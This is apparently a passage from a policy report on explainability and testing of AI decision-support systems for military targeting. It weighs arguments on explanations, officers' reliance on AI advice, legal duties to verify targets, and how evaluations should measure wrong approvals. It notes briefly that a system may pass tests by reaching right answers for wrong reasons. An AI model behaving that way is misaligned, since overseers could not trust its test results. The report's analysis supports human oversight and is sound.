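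- **Proportionality:** they must weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, which changes with the course of the war. If software has already weighed the two in a way that nobody can inspect, commanders lose control of that judgement.
- **Precautions:** they must verify the target, which requires knowing what information led to the nomination and how the system weighed it.

Wood argues that explanations mainly help the engineers who build and repair a system. Soldiers need to predict when it will fail, and they learn to do so through testing, training and long experience with that particular system. Wood compares them to dog handlers, who can't read a dog's mind but know its habits. A stranger with a written guide to the dog's sniffing would predict its behaviour less well than the handler would. Wood also fears that armies will treat explainability as a box to tick and let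 poorly trained people operate any system that provides explanations.

Behavioural evidence supports part of each argument. Sullivan mentions a common belief that more accurate models are harder to explain. If so, requiring explainability would help only if officers used the explanations to catch more mistakes than the less accurate model added. Suppose an opaque model is wrong in 10% of nominations and an explainable one in 15%. In the first convoy experiment, a short reason cut acceptance of wrong advice from 54% to 19%. At those rates, officers would approve 5.4 wrong targets per 100 nominations with the opaque model and 2.9 with the explainable one. But Tatasciore and colleagues' detailed display cut acceptance of wrong advice only from 28% to 27%. Officers would then approve 2.8 wrong targets with the opaque model and 4.1 with the explainable one. A rule that merely requires an explanation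 could therefore make targeting worse.

Wood's argument relies on soldiers learning how reliable a system is. West Point cadets followed a well-tested adviser more often than a less-tested one, although it was no more accurate. Kokje and colleagues cite a face-matching study in which people adjusted their reliance on an AI to its real accuracy without being told what that was. In another study they cite, people based their reliance on whatever accuracy figure the researchers gave them, even if it was false. Test results can therefore help officers decide how much to rely on a system, but only if the results are honestly reported and apply to the war the officers are fighting.

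Officers can learn less reliably from experience with a targeting system than handlers can from working with a dog. A handler sees at once when the dog is wrong, but an officer may never learn who was in a building. Even clear feedback may not be enough, since *Doctors vs. Algorithms* found that physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI's suggestions. Wood also wants dedicated handlers who know one system, or a few linked ones, very well, which would be hard to arrange for software as widely used as Maven.

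Good test results also don't show which nominations are wrong. An officer who approves everything from a system that is 90% accurate will approve all of its mistakes. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the objectives are military. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) thinks this rule probably also binds states through customary law. A tested error rate can help an officer decide how much checking a nomination needs, but the officer can't use it to determine who is in a building on the day of an attack.

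In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, raises a further problem with relying on tests. A system may pass them by reaching right answers for wrong reasons, and the same reasoning could later produce disastrous mistakes. This supports Wood's view that engineers need explanations of the model, which would let them look for such reasoning before an army uses the system.

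"Explanation" can mean evidence about the target or an account of how the model works, and separating the two makes the dispute easier to settle. Sullivan's case is strongest for the evidence, because an officer can't verify a target without it. Wood is probably right that an account of the model is more useful to engineers, since an officer in a hurry can rarely test it. An army could reasonably require the officer's screen to show source data, contrary evidence and tested error rates, and require engineers to investigate the model's reasoning before deployment.

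Wolf points out that much of the protection must come before an officer sees a screen. Commanders decide who counts as a lawful target, how to find such people and which characteristics to search for. Lavender reportedly rated most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 and proposed those above a threshold as targets. A badly chosen threshold could fill the list with civilians, even if the interface explained each name well.

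### What official documents require

The main official texts in this debate date from 2021 to 2024, and none prescribes particular explanation features or an acceptable error rate.

According to Wood, the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons includes explainability as a relevant factor. The directive concerns weapon systems rather than decision support systems. The US-led political declaration on military AI doesn't mention explainability, but it asks for methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation that are "transparent and auditable". Sullivan criticises this wording for covering the parts that go into a model but not the model itself.

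NATO's 2021 AI strategy included the principle of "Explainability and Traceability", under which military AI should be "appropriately understandable and transparent". The 2024 revision kept the principle but, as Sullivan notes, included no goals for achieving it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has come closest to describing what a decision support system (DSS) should let people do. In its observations on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned from Arthur Holland Michel, the ICRC makes non-binding recommendations that users be able to understand and challenge the output and check it against another source, and that they have time to deliberate. It also considers that relying on a single DSS output to decide whether a target is lawful is unlikely to satisfy the duty to assess all available information.

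In 2026, Boothby still considers it an open question how trustworthy a military AI system must be. He suggests that states may need different thresholds for different uses, and that commanders may assume a system their state issues is lawful within its stated limits. That would leave much of the responsibility with the people who test the system. The United States now has less capacity for some of this work. Shoker and Dorsey report in *Testing the Limits* that the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians shrank from about 40 staff to nine during 2025.

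### What an evaluation should measure

The most important results are the share of correct nominations that officers approve and the share of wrong ones. Suppose officers review 100 nominations, 70 of them correct, on an old display and a new one. The last row counts each correct strike as a benefit of 1 and each wrong strike as a harm of 4, which matches a threshold of 80%.

| | Old display | New display |
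|---|---|---|
| **Right nominations approved** | 56 of 70 | 66 of 70 |
| **Wrong nominations approved** | 14 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| **Approval rate** | 70% | 70% |
| **Benefit minus harm** | 0 | 50 |

Officers using the new display approve ten fewer wrong targets, but the approval rate is the same for both displays. Trust ratings could also miss this improvement or even move in the opposite direction, as they did in the first convoy experiment.

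Such a test needs about 200 wrong nominations per display to reliably detect a fall in wrong approvals from 20% to 10%, and more if only a few officers review them. If one nomination in ten is wrong, officers would have to review about 2,000 per display. Researchers can plant extra mistakes to save time, but they should then weight the results by how often the real system errs. Officers who see many mistakes may also become more suspicious than they would be at work.

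The planted mistakes should include the kinds a real system makes, such as relying on old evidence, picking the wrong building or mistaking a civilian use for a military one. Boothby adds that testers should check whether the system warns its operator when it malfunctions, for instance after an enemy has hacked it. Testers should also put an analyst's name on some nominations, for comparison.

Shoker and Dorsey argue that armies should test the model, data, interface, staff and command together, at the speed of real operations. A display that helps officers with 10 minutes to decide may be no help to those with 20 seconds, so researchers should report both approval rates at each speed. They should also record how much time officers spend, without treating speed as a measure of success. Shoker and Dorsey cite a Pentagon claim that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information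 about civilians by 97% in an Army exercise. The figure does not show whether the faster checks were as accurate as the slower ones.
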